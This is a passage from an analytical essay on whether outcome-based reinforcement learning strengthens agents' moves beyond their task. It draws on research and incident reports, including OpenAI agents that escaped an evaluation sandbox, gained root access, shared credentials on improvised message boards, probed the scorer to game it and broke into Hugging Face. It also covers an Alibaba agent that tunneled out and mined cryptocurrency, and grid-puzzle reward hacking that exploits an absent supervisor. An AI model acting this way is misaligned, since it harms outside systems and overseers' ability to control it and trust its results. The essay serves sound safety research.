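The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Every token in the successful rollout, including the ones that entered the password, gets more than two and a half times the advantage that a success received in the evenly divided group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, advantages are larger on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With 16 rollouts per task,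 as in NVIDIA's latest training, a lone success gets +3.87.

A group with one success in eight still moves the model less overall than an evenly divided group. Bay and Yearick prove that the combined update equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction of the successes and that of the failures. The standard deviation is 0.33 with one success in eight and 0.5 with four. They also describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide rewards by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the lone success would get +0.875 and each success in the even group +0.5, so the lone success's large push is partly due to the developer's choice of algorithm.

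The lack of other rewarded routes probably matters more than the multiplier. On a normal task, in-scope repairs also earn a reward of 1. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that when several routes earn full reward, GRPO settles on the one that was most probable at the start. If an agent succeeded by reading the code in 40 percent of attempts and by using the password in 2 percent, the password route's share of the successes would shrink during training. When only the password route works, every success strengthens it.

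The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and such unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that 44 percent of groups of eight attempts would be unanimous, and 32 percent of groups of 16. If the password route occurred in 1 percent of attempts at the broken task and always worked, every attempt would fail in about 92 percent of groups of eight. Nearly all the rest would contain a single success.

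A filter like DeepSeek's, which drops tasks that go unsolved in a hundred tries, can miss a broken task. If some route to the reward works in 1 percent of tries, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of a hundred tries will succeed and keep the task in the training set. Developers do sometimes miss impossible tasks, as happened in an OpenAI evaluation.

Graders also make mistakes. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, a grader that passes some wrong answers at random only slows learning, as long as it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. They found the same boundary when they trained a language model with 3 billion weights to write Python and corrupted its rewards. This result is less reassuring about the password, because using it passes the grader every time and so earns as much reward as a real repair.

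### What limits the effect

The model has to make the move before training can strengthen it. Rad and colleagues show that in their equations a route with zero starting probability stays at zero. Language models rarely assign an action exactly zero probability, but training has few chances to strengthen a very rare move. At NVIDIA's 1,024 rollouts per batch, a move that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts would appear in roughly one batch in ten. Supervised fine-tuning can raise that starting rate if the worked examples contain the move.

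*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a formula for how training changes a single token's score, from which the model computes the token's probability. The change is proportional to the learning rate, the token's current probability and its advantage. A rarely chosen token's score therefore changes little at first, even if its advantage is large, so a move becomes more common only slowly after it first appears.

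Penalizing a move can weaken or reverse its reinforcement. If a developer subtracts an amount c from the reward whenever the model makes a move, training strengthens the move only if it raises the chance of success by more than c. Probing raised success from 25 to 75 percent in the example, so c would have to exceed 0.5 to discourage it. For a move that raises success from 90 to 93 percent, a penalty of 0.05 is enough. Penalties on length and time therefore mainly discourage extra reasoning and searches that add little. They do little to discourage a login, which may take one short command and save many turns. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait directly, but this requires a way to detect the trait in each rollout.

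Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. *DeepSeekMath* used a multiple of 0.04. At that setting, raising the probability of a single yes-or-no decision from 1 percent to 90 percent would incur a penalty of about 0.15. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this penalty outweighs the gain from a move that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, but not from one that raises it by 50. The penalty slows the adoption of useful moves and can hold back marginal ones. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics with tools, leaves it out to encourage exploration. GRPO also limits how far each batch can change a token's probability. Rad and colleagues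 find that, when steps are small, this limit doesn't alter the main direction of learning.

Resetting the environment between episodes removes most of the reward for hoarding. An episode is the period over which the algorithm adds up rewards for one attempt. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the total stops when the attempt ends. If the harness then deletes the container, anything the model saved for later, such as a server account or downloaded logs, adds nothing to its reward.

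Files, accounts or memory notes that persist between episodes would change this only partly. If the model finds a leftover password in a later attempt, it may succeed because of it, and the update will strengthen using the password. The earlier attempt gets no credit for leaving it unless the developer counts the reward from several tasks together. Resets also don't discourage stockpiling within an episode. In a rollout of up to two hours, collecting access early in case it becomes useful can improve the final result.

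### Reinforced moves and planned moves

In the group of eight, the update raised the probability of probing after a certain kind of prompt. The calculation didn't require the model to predict what probing would achieve. A model can therefore learn to probe because probing preceded reward, much as an animal learns to press a lever.

A model that plans could make a move that had never been rewarded. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Such a model could look for a maintainer's password the first time it needed one. It might know from pretraining that servers keep logs and that passwords open servers, and put the two together.

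Training can also strengthen planning itself. If rollouts in which the model works out what it needs succeed more often, the update makes that kind of reasoning more likely, and the reasoning may later lead to moves that never appeared in training. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single neural network could learn to plan this way without a separate planning component, though they consider it an open question how much existing models do so. If the training records contain no password use, then training did not directly reinforce that move, but it could still have contributed to it.

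Behavior alone often fits both accounts. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When testers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. It may have learned to walk toward any key it saw, or it may have learned to treat collecting keys as a goal and pursued that goal competently. It evidently wasn't planning to open boxes, because a planner with that goal would have stopped once it had enough keys.

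More informative experiments change whether the move is useful. Testers could truthfully tell the model that the server's logs are empty, or put the missing data file in the prompt. A model that plans how to pass the task's tests should then stop looking for a way into the server, while a model acting from a reinforced habit should keep looking. The change has to be unfamiliar, because a model that often saw such notices in training could have learned to stop when it sees them, without predicting anything. Testers could also move the data file somewhere that no training task had used. A model that plans should be able to work out how to reach it, while one with a narrow habit would look in the usual places.

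The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. A model may write that it needs the logs, but the same reward shaped both the explanation and the action. Ngo and colleagues cite a study by Turpin and colleagues in which language models used shortcuts, such as choosing "A" because the earlier correct answers had all been "A", and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned them.

A developer can get better evidence by changing the training. One model would train on tasks where probing sometimes helps, and a second on matched tasks where it never does. If probing became more common because it had earned reward, the first model should probe more often in later saved copies, as successful probes accumulate, and the second should not. The arithmetic experiment has this design, since the questions were the same in every condition and only the accuracy of the suggestions varied. To study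 access, a developer could use two sets of coding tasks that differ only in whether logging in to another server ever helps, train a model on each, and then test both models on a task that doesn't need the login.

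## Gathering information and using more compute within the task

Searching and reasoning are easier to study than logging in to other servers, because developers want models to search and reason and usually give them the means to do so. Several groups have trained models on tasks where searching or longer reasoning helps, and measured what changed. A few have also checked whether the trained models search or reason for longer even when this doesn't help.

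### Learning to ask and explore

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) created ten groups of text-based tasks in which an agent must gather information to succeed. In twenty questions, the agent asks another model about a hidden topic. In the "bandit" task, it has 20 tries to work out which of several options gives the highest average reward. The other groups include Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and customer service.

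The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on its own attempts. The model usually tried each task 20 times, with settings that encouraged variety. The researchers paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a random one that had failed or taken much longer. After supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, they used preference optimization, which makes the better attempt in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Like GRPO, this method selects whole attempts by their results, but it also favors attempts that take fewer turns.

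The model's success rate rose on all ten task groups, by an average of 47 percent of its original value. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. Success rose from 42.25 to 62.25 percent when the bandit task was left out of training, but hardly improved when Mastermind was.

The model trained on all ten groups also needed fewer turns on average, apparently because it had learned to ask better questions. The selection rule favored this because a wasted question made an attempt less likely to be the fastest success. Tajwar and colleagues say they want the model to be curious only about information a task requires. But all their tasks required gathering some information, so the experiment can't show what the model would do if it already had the answer.

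*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate websites. The starting 12-billion-weight model solved about 23 percent of 62 test tasks from the WebArena benchmark. When prompted to check again before finishing, it solved at least 28 percent. Using similar compute for longer reasoning at each step, or for choosing among several candidate actions, gained less than 3 percent. Another click can reveal facts that the agent couldn't get from more reasoning.

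Shen and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 tasks, with an outcome reward, and gradually raised the number of steps it could take. It improved by 9 percent on one benchmark and 8 percent on another. They report that the trained agent started new searches or backtracked on complex tasks and took efficient paths on simple ones. If so, it explored more mainly where exploring helped. The gradual increase in steps may have contributed to this. They chose it because they were concerned that an agent allowed many steps would learn to click links blindly.

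Outcome reward can also produce too little exploration. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, say that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often struggle on tasks that require active exploration. They instead train agents across several episodes, so that information an agent finds in an early attempt can help it earn reward in a later one. Credit then no longer stops at the end of each episode, which was one of the limits described earlier. They report better results on unfamiliar tasks than with ordinary training.

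### Searching for what the model already knows

The clearest evidence of needless gathering comes from question answering. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could answer from memory or query a search engine, and they rewarded only the final answer. By step 50 of training, the model had almost stopped answering without searching. Redundant searches, meaning those made after the model had found enough evidence, rose throughout training to about half of all searches.

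GRPO provides no learning signal on a question that the model always answers correctly, whether or not it searches. The extra searching on such questions therefore probably came from training on other questions where searching did help, since the model uses the same weights for both. Tang and colleagues also found that the share of questions the model could answer from memory, without searching, rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300, so always searching became more wasteful as training went on.

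They also compared finished models on seven sets of questions. Search-R1, an earlier model trained with an outcome reward, searched unnecessarily on 82.8 percent of the questions it could answer from memory. A model fine-tuned on successful attempts, without reinforcement learning, did so on 52.5 percent. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so we can't tell how much of the unnecessary searching either kind of training caused.

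The standard for "could answer from memory" is also loose. During training, Tang and colleagues classified a question as not needing a search if at least two attempts without one succeeded. A model that gets a question right only some of the time may well do better by looking it up, so some of the searches they count as unnecessary were probably worth making, since searching carried no penalty.

A search count can also overstate how much information a model gathers. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists several faults in search agents trained only on outcomes. Some agents repeat the same query, which adds to the count but usually brings in nothing new. Others answer from memory when the question requires a search. Outcome reward evidently doesn't push every agent to search more, and its effect probably depends on how often searching and guessing succeed early in training.

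Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what agents do when searching stops working. They gave each agent eight actions to answer a question, and in some runs replaced every search result with a paragraph about something else. The agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

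In the same test, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 percent of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45 percent. A longer run of failures did not make it more likely to stop at any given step. Training on search outcomes had not taught it to stop when the source failed. But general-purpose models that the researchers had not trained for the test also kept searching, so such training may not be the cause of the persistent searching.

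Some agents also used all the actions they were allowed. When Zhang and colleagues stated the limit in the prompt, models with 7 or 8 billion weights tended to answer on the last permitted action. Doubling the limit from 8 actions to 16 roughly doubled the number of calls they made to the failing source, but they answered no more questions correctly. An agent trying to gather as much as it could might behave this way, but so would one that simply put off answering until the limit.

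### A test for needless gathering

It would be easier to interpret these results if the testers knew that the agent already had what it needed. In the date-library task, they could put the maintainers' fix in the prompt, along with a record showing that it passes the tests. A second version of the task would leave both out. Testers would run the model on both versions, before and after training, and count its searches. Then

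spillover = (increase in searches with the answer supplied) / (increase in searches without it).

Suppose training raises the average number of searches from 3 to 7 when the model has to find the fault, and from 1 to 2 when the prompt contains the fix. Spillover is the second increase divided by the first, which is 1/4 here. It would be 0 if training increased searching only where searching helps, and 1 if it increased searching equally in both cases. The ratio becomes unstable if the first increase is small, so testers should report both increases along with the ratio. They could count reasoning tokens or logins in the same way.

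A model may have good reason to check a fix that someone hands it. Subtracting the number of searches it made before training accounts for the checking it already did, but training may also have taught it to check more carefully. Testers could therefore apply a small, stated penalty to each search, because continuing to search despite the penalty is harder to justify when the model already has a confirmed answer. They would also need the comparison model described earlier, trained on matched tasks where the move never helps, in case reinforcement learning makes every rollout longer for some unrelated reason.

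Any such test requires judging how much certainty is enough. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as a rise in resource use out of proportion to the gain in correct answers, measured in tokens per correct answer. It argues that no universal threshold exists, because a medical diagnosis can justify searches that a casual conversation doesn't. Supplying a confirmed answer reduces this problem, since almost nobody would want a model that already has one to run twenty searches.

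### Longer reasoning and the length bias

A model can use more compute by writing more before it answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. Its responses grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work and correct itself. On that interpretation, longer reasoning is a general strategy that outcome reward strengthened because it led to correct answers.

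Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth in response length could come from the division by length in GRPO's original formula. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000. After the division, each token is weighted by −0.002 in the short answer and −0.0002 in the long one, so the update discourages the long answer less per token. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

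The net effect depends on how often the model fails. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that on a hard training set, where most attempts are wrong, the formula favors longer responses until the model solves most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) fits this explanation, since a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct ones.

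Liu and colleagues tested their argument by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with their variant, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by response length. Responses grew longer as reward rose under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after reward began to level off. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

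So the bias explains some of the growth, but probably not all of it. After Liu and colleagues removed the division, responses still got longer as reward rose, as premise 2 would predict if the extra reasoning helped. They didn't rerun DeepSeek's much larger training, so their experiment doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the formula. They also found that the pretrained model behind R1-Zero already produced phrases such as "wait" and rechecked its work. These behaviors became more common with training, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

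Developers now treat the bias as a known fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate. *λ-GRPO* (2025) says that such corrections only partly remove the bias. If Tang and colleagues' outcome-only run used the same division, it could have inflated the redundant searches they observed, because a failed attempt with many extra queries is also long. So if a move becomes more common during training, that is weak evidence for premise 2 unless the researchers have ruled out the formula as the cause.

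### Penalties and budgets

GRPO can greatly magnify a small length penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and get a reward of 1. Their advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If four of the attempts are long and each loses 0.01, the standard deviation becomes 0.005, and the short attempts get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Correct and incorrect attempts get the same advantages when half the attempts are correct.

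*EFRame* (2025) warns that the same thing happens when every attempt is wrong, and the model learns to make its failed attempts shorter. Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common, as Bay and Yearick calculated, so a penalty meant as a minor correction can account for a large share of the updates.

Penalties on searching can fail too. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to every search, the model stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed around step 250. Their own method penalizes searches only when the answer is correct. It penalizes every search if the model can answer the question from memory, and otherwise only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt needed. The penalty starts only after the model has learned to search.

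With this method, 6.3 percent of the 7-billion-weight model's searches were redundant, compared with 18.9 percent for Search-R1. Its accuracy was also higher, at 48.7 percent compared with 42.9. At least in question answering, then, a model can learn to search without making so many needless searches. But the developers had to estimate when a search was needed, which is much harder in a long coding task.

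In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete requests by writing code that operated simulated apps. Separate experiments limited the agents' tokens, turns or calls to the apps, and the harness reported the remaining budget at every turn. One version, rewarded only for success, spent more on harder tasks but about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated. Overspending never reduced its reward, so training gave it no incentive to economize.

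Other versions lost reward when they went over budget. The simplest rule gave full reward for success within the budget and nothing otherwise. Agents trained this way, or with several of the more elaborate penalties, succeeded within budget more often and adjusted how much they used to the stated limit, including limits they had not seen in training. They also improved on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. When the budget limited app calls, the agents made many more calls on hard tasks but used little of any extra allowance, unlike the agents with the failing search engine, which kept going when the limit was higher.

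The budget limited turns but not app calls. When Lamb and colleagues limited turns, agents trained to stay within the limit made more app calls per turn, about 1.9 with a limit of 10 turns and about 1.5 with a limit of 32, compared with about one for the agent trained on success alone. The prompt had suggested combining calls, so this was sensible rather than devious. But a developer who pays for calls rather than turns might not save money by limiting turns.

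The form of the penalty also matters. Lamb and colleagues list several penalties that developers already use. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained with a penalty that grows from the first action, while the developer of Kimi K3 used a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget. In Lamb and colleagues' own tests, a reward of −1 for any overrun generally produced the best compliance, but reduced success within budget compared with the simple rule. Under that reward, an agent scores higher by failing within the budget than by finishing the task slightly over it.

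Few studies let an agent obtain compute rather than just spend it. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents choose from a marketplace of tools, each with a price per call. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes training an agent to decide how to use an assigned number of searches on a question. *BAMAS* (2025) trains a policy to decide how several models should work together, with strong penalties for exceeding the user's budget and modest rewards for staying below it. All three fix the budget before the agent starts. A more direct experiment would let an agent ask for more processors or a longer time limit, reward only the final result, and test whether the agent still asks for them on tasks it can finish without them.

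The outcome-only search experiment is the best support here for premise 2, because searching became the model's default even though Tang and colleagues never rewarded it. It also somewhat supports premise 4, since the model kept searching after it had enough evidence. But the developers had supplied the search engine, and every query was within scope. How many searches an agent wastes may not predict whether it would use a stolen password to get a file it needs. An Alibaba agent diverted GPUs during training, and testing whether outcome reward also strengthens moves like that requires environments where the useful resource is off limits.

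## Gaining access and resources beyond the task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report on the attack also covers how the models had behaved during training. OpenAI's researchers searched millions of rollouts from past training and evaluation runs for similar behavior, checking the models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs. In these rollouts, the useful resource was often off limits, whereas the experiments on searching and budgets gave agents every resource they used.

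### Access that earned reward in training

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set the post's updated time to noon on a date in April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely, gained root access (full control of the machine) and used it to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it gained access to the hidden copy and put that program in its submission unchanged. Both agents received a positive reward, and OpenAI says that such rewards can reinforce further out-of-scope behavior.

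The first case closely resembles the earlier example of the missing data file and the maintainer's password. If the interface offered no permitted way to set the time, only rollouts that went out of scope could earn the reward, and a rare success gets a large advantage. In the library task, an agent could also have earned the reward by testing inputs and writing a matching program. Training would have strengthened those rollouts too, so we can't tell from this case alone which route it favored.

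OpenAI also found that the rate of what it calls out-of-bounds infrastructure probing increased over part of one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. Cheating in a broader sense also increased over these runs, but most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. As in the date-library example, reading the version history may be within scope, and OpenAI acknowledges that developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts. The increase in probing is therefore better evidence about access than the increase in cheating.

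Probing was especially common when an agent's expected tools or internet connection were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says it can't easily ensure that every task has an intended solution at the scale of its training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its environment blocked the internet. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages to many containers.

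Four days later, in another training run, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, a third agent looked for that file on Hugging Face, using a customer's access token that was already exposed on the internet. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the package server, partly by using information they had left there for one another.

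These agents were looking for something their tasks needed, so the incidents are poor evidence that agents acquire access or resources out of habit. They are also incomplete evidence for premise 2, because OpenAI doesn't report what reward the May attempts received.

Deleting a container after a rollout doesn't remove such notes, because they are on a server that many containers share. In a July evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on that server and used them to regain administrator access. Evaluations don't change a model's weights, but in training, succeeding with such keys would make the model more likely to use them again, as with the leftover password described earlier.

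OpenAI trained its models to work with other agents through a dedicated collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents in training improvised other ways to communicate when the tool was unavailable, and training reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. One possible reason is that shared answers affect the result of a task far more often than harmless notes do.

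### Impossible tasks and large budgets

The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full ability. It later found that such behavior was far rarer under its production prompts.

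No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so agents were nearly 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as a solved one. OpenAI concluded that the unsolved tasks were a significant reason why agents probed their environment and found the board.

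Agents sought access mostly on tasks they had not solved, which suggests that most looked elsewhere because the permitted route had failed. If they sought access indiscriminately, they would also do so on tasks they could solve. But agents also finish easy tasks sooner, which gives them less time to discover the board.

OpenAI gave agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, some far larger than customers can use, and found that agents that could work for longer were more likely to probe their environment and eventually join the board. The extra time alone could explain this, even if longer reasoning didn't make agents more inclined to probe or join. For example, an agent with a 1 percent chance of finding the board in any hour has about a 21 percent chance of finding it within 24 hours and about a 38 percent chance within 48 hours.

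The main model wasn't a typical product of outcome-based training either. OpenAI had trained this internal research model to be more persistent and to collaborate better with other agents, among other abilities. Training for persistence could increase access-seeking even if access had never been rewarded, because a model that gives up on an impossible task won't go on to look for other ways to get access.

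The research model's special training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5 percent of the agents involved, and the research model ran about 95 percent. These shares don't show which model was more inclined to join, since they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

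For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, most from the days of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers of Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

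To find out why agents took part, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. A transcript could get several labels.

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
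| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. OpenAI's account instead describes the agents as trying to find the solutions online. Looking for a way to fool the scorer is much closer to a generic instrumental strategy, because it would have helped with every task, while a stolen solution helps with only one.

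Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't rely on this method. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version didn't check this, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

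The agents therefore did not need to break into Hugging Face to pass, although they had a reason to think it would help. This looks like reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by what the model believes its grader rewards. A habit of gaining access, learned because access had often preceded reward, would not explain why the agents worked so hard to evade a check they had only read about.

The same gap in scoring may affect the count of unsolved tasks. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators consider about 30 to 40 percent of the target programs impossible to attack in the intended way, yet models had correctly answered 78 percent of the tasks. Either the creators' estimate is too high or some of those answers came from an unintended route. A training grader that checks only the flag would reward the intended and unintended routes equally.

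Some agents did seek access for more general reasons. The first agent able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that the logs there might contain new ideas even if they held no solution, and that its large budget allowed it to help others. Another wrote that gaining generic capabilities could be useful to its peers. By July 13, agents also held administrator credentials for the package server, but Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether or how the agents used them. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Accounts that the models never used would be evidence that they acquire access out of habit, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 22 went unused.

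The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their scope, but this usually did not stop them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few declined to take part or limited what they did, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed an agent's actions.

Other behavior doesn't look like agents gathering power for themselves. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own rollouts, so that the others could learn how the system worked. Many of these volunteers thought they had already ruined their chance of passing, so they had less to lose. Even so, rewarding each rollout only for its own result gives an agent no reason to help the others. Their training in collaboration is a more plausible source of this behavior, as one OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators.

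These findings should be read with caution. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and found that it often made mistakes and adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing. They didn't have time to check the labels in the table closely. The 100 agents were also mostly copies of one model reading the same message board, so the counts carry less information than 100 independent cases would. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or check OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence that probing rose during training.

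### Diverted GPUs at Alibaba

Alibaba reported a case in which an agent gained resources that had no apparent use for its tasks. Its engineers were training ROME, a model for programming and other long tasks that use tools, when a firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several runs, each time coinciding with rollouts in which the agent had called tools and run code.

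In one instance, the agent opened a tunnel from one of Alibaba's cloud machines to an outside address, creating a route for remote access. The engineers also found that it had used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. They describe these events as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and say that no prompt asked for tunneling or mining and the tasks required neither.

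These statements are hard to reconcile because the engineers don't identify a purpose for the mining. Mining uses compute to earn money, and here it took compute away from training. The engineers report no evidence that the agent was trying to get more compute for its tasks.

This appears to be the closest match to premise 4 among these incidents, because the agent took something it was not allowed to use and did not need. But the evidence linking this behavior to reward is weak. The engineers give no rates, no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning and no test in which they changed the reward. They also saw no clear pattern over time, whereas an action that training reinforces should generally become more common.

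Mining that didn't help with the task could still have been reinforced if it happened to occur in successful rollouts, as with the traits that Soubki and colleagues studied. ROME could also have learned to mine before reinforcement learning, when it trained on a large amount of computer code and about 300 billion tokens of agent behavior generated by other models. Instructions for mining and tunneling are easy to find online, and that material may have included some. The engineers don't test either explanation.

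### Other explanations for the increase in probing

OpenAI measured the increase across rollouts from different points in training, and the tasks may have changed over that time as well as the model. If faulty tasks became more common, or agents got more time, probing would increase even if the model's tendencies stayed the same. OpenAI could separate these effects with a before-and-after comparison like the one proposed for needless searching, giving an early and a late copy of the model the same working and broken tasks. If the model has learned a habit of seeking access and resources, the late copy should probe more even on the working tasks.

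Agents could also have learned from one another's notes without any change to the weights. By late May, an agent that looked around the package server could find notes from agents that had done so earlier. More notes would then lead to more probing, regardless of what training rewarded.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI happened to replace the package server on July 6, which erased the messages. New evaluation rollouts began the next day, and within a day some agents had improvised another message board. A few hours later, an agent that was unaware of this board set up a second one, which became the center of the attack. The models evidently didn't need old notes to start communicating this way. Reinforcement during training could explain this, but so could general ability, since a capable enough model might have the same idea the first time it faced an impossible task and a shared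 server.

Another possible explanation is that the agent imitates text from pretraining. That text includes many accounts of people breaking into computers, and an ExploitGym task casts the agent as an attacker from the start. OpenAI evidently takes this possibility seriously, because it now plans to filter out model-generated training text that could introduce misbehavior. Imitation could well explain why an agent first tried to gain access, but it is a less convincing explanation for an increase during reinforcement learning, which came after pretraining. It is also less convincing when the task is to publish a social media post at a certain time, because that request doesn't cast the agent as a hacker.

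The cases also aren't a random sample. OpenAI examined these training runs because the resulting model had attacked another company, and searched them for similar behavior. The same search of runs that produced better-behaved models might find less of it, or a similar increase that never led to an incident. The count depends on a monitor detecting probing in the model's written reasoning, so it could rise because the model described its actions more openly. At Alibaba, the engineers learned of the problem from a firewall, which would miss an agent that read files without permission.

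Reward still probably caused at least part of the increase. OpenAI found rollouts in which gaining access led to success and earned a positive reward, but its findings don't show how much of the increase came from such rewards.

### Small models trained on a flawed reward

Researchers can control these other factors by training a model themselves. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid described in text. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using GRPO with four rollouts per group. In two of the puzzles, the observed reward used to train the model differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted.

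In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the observed reward comes from stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction, so the agent can collect it by moving back and forth over a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut through a forbidden square. This always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present.

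Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward. After training on Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-weight models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, whereas an agent that completed laps well would score about 50. On Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-weight model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden. The largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, but the budget ran out before its training had fully settled.

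Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning on the flawed reward produced the gap. They compared the same models before and after training, which isolates the effect of training much better than OpenAI's comparison does. But the untrained models could hardly play, so they may have lacked the skill to exploit the reward rather than the tendency. GPT-5-mini, which they did not train on these puzzles, already showed such a gap on Absent Supervisor, with 28 observed and 13 hidden.

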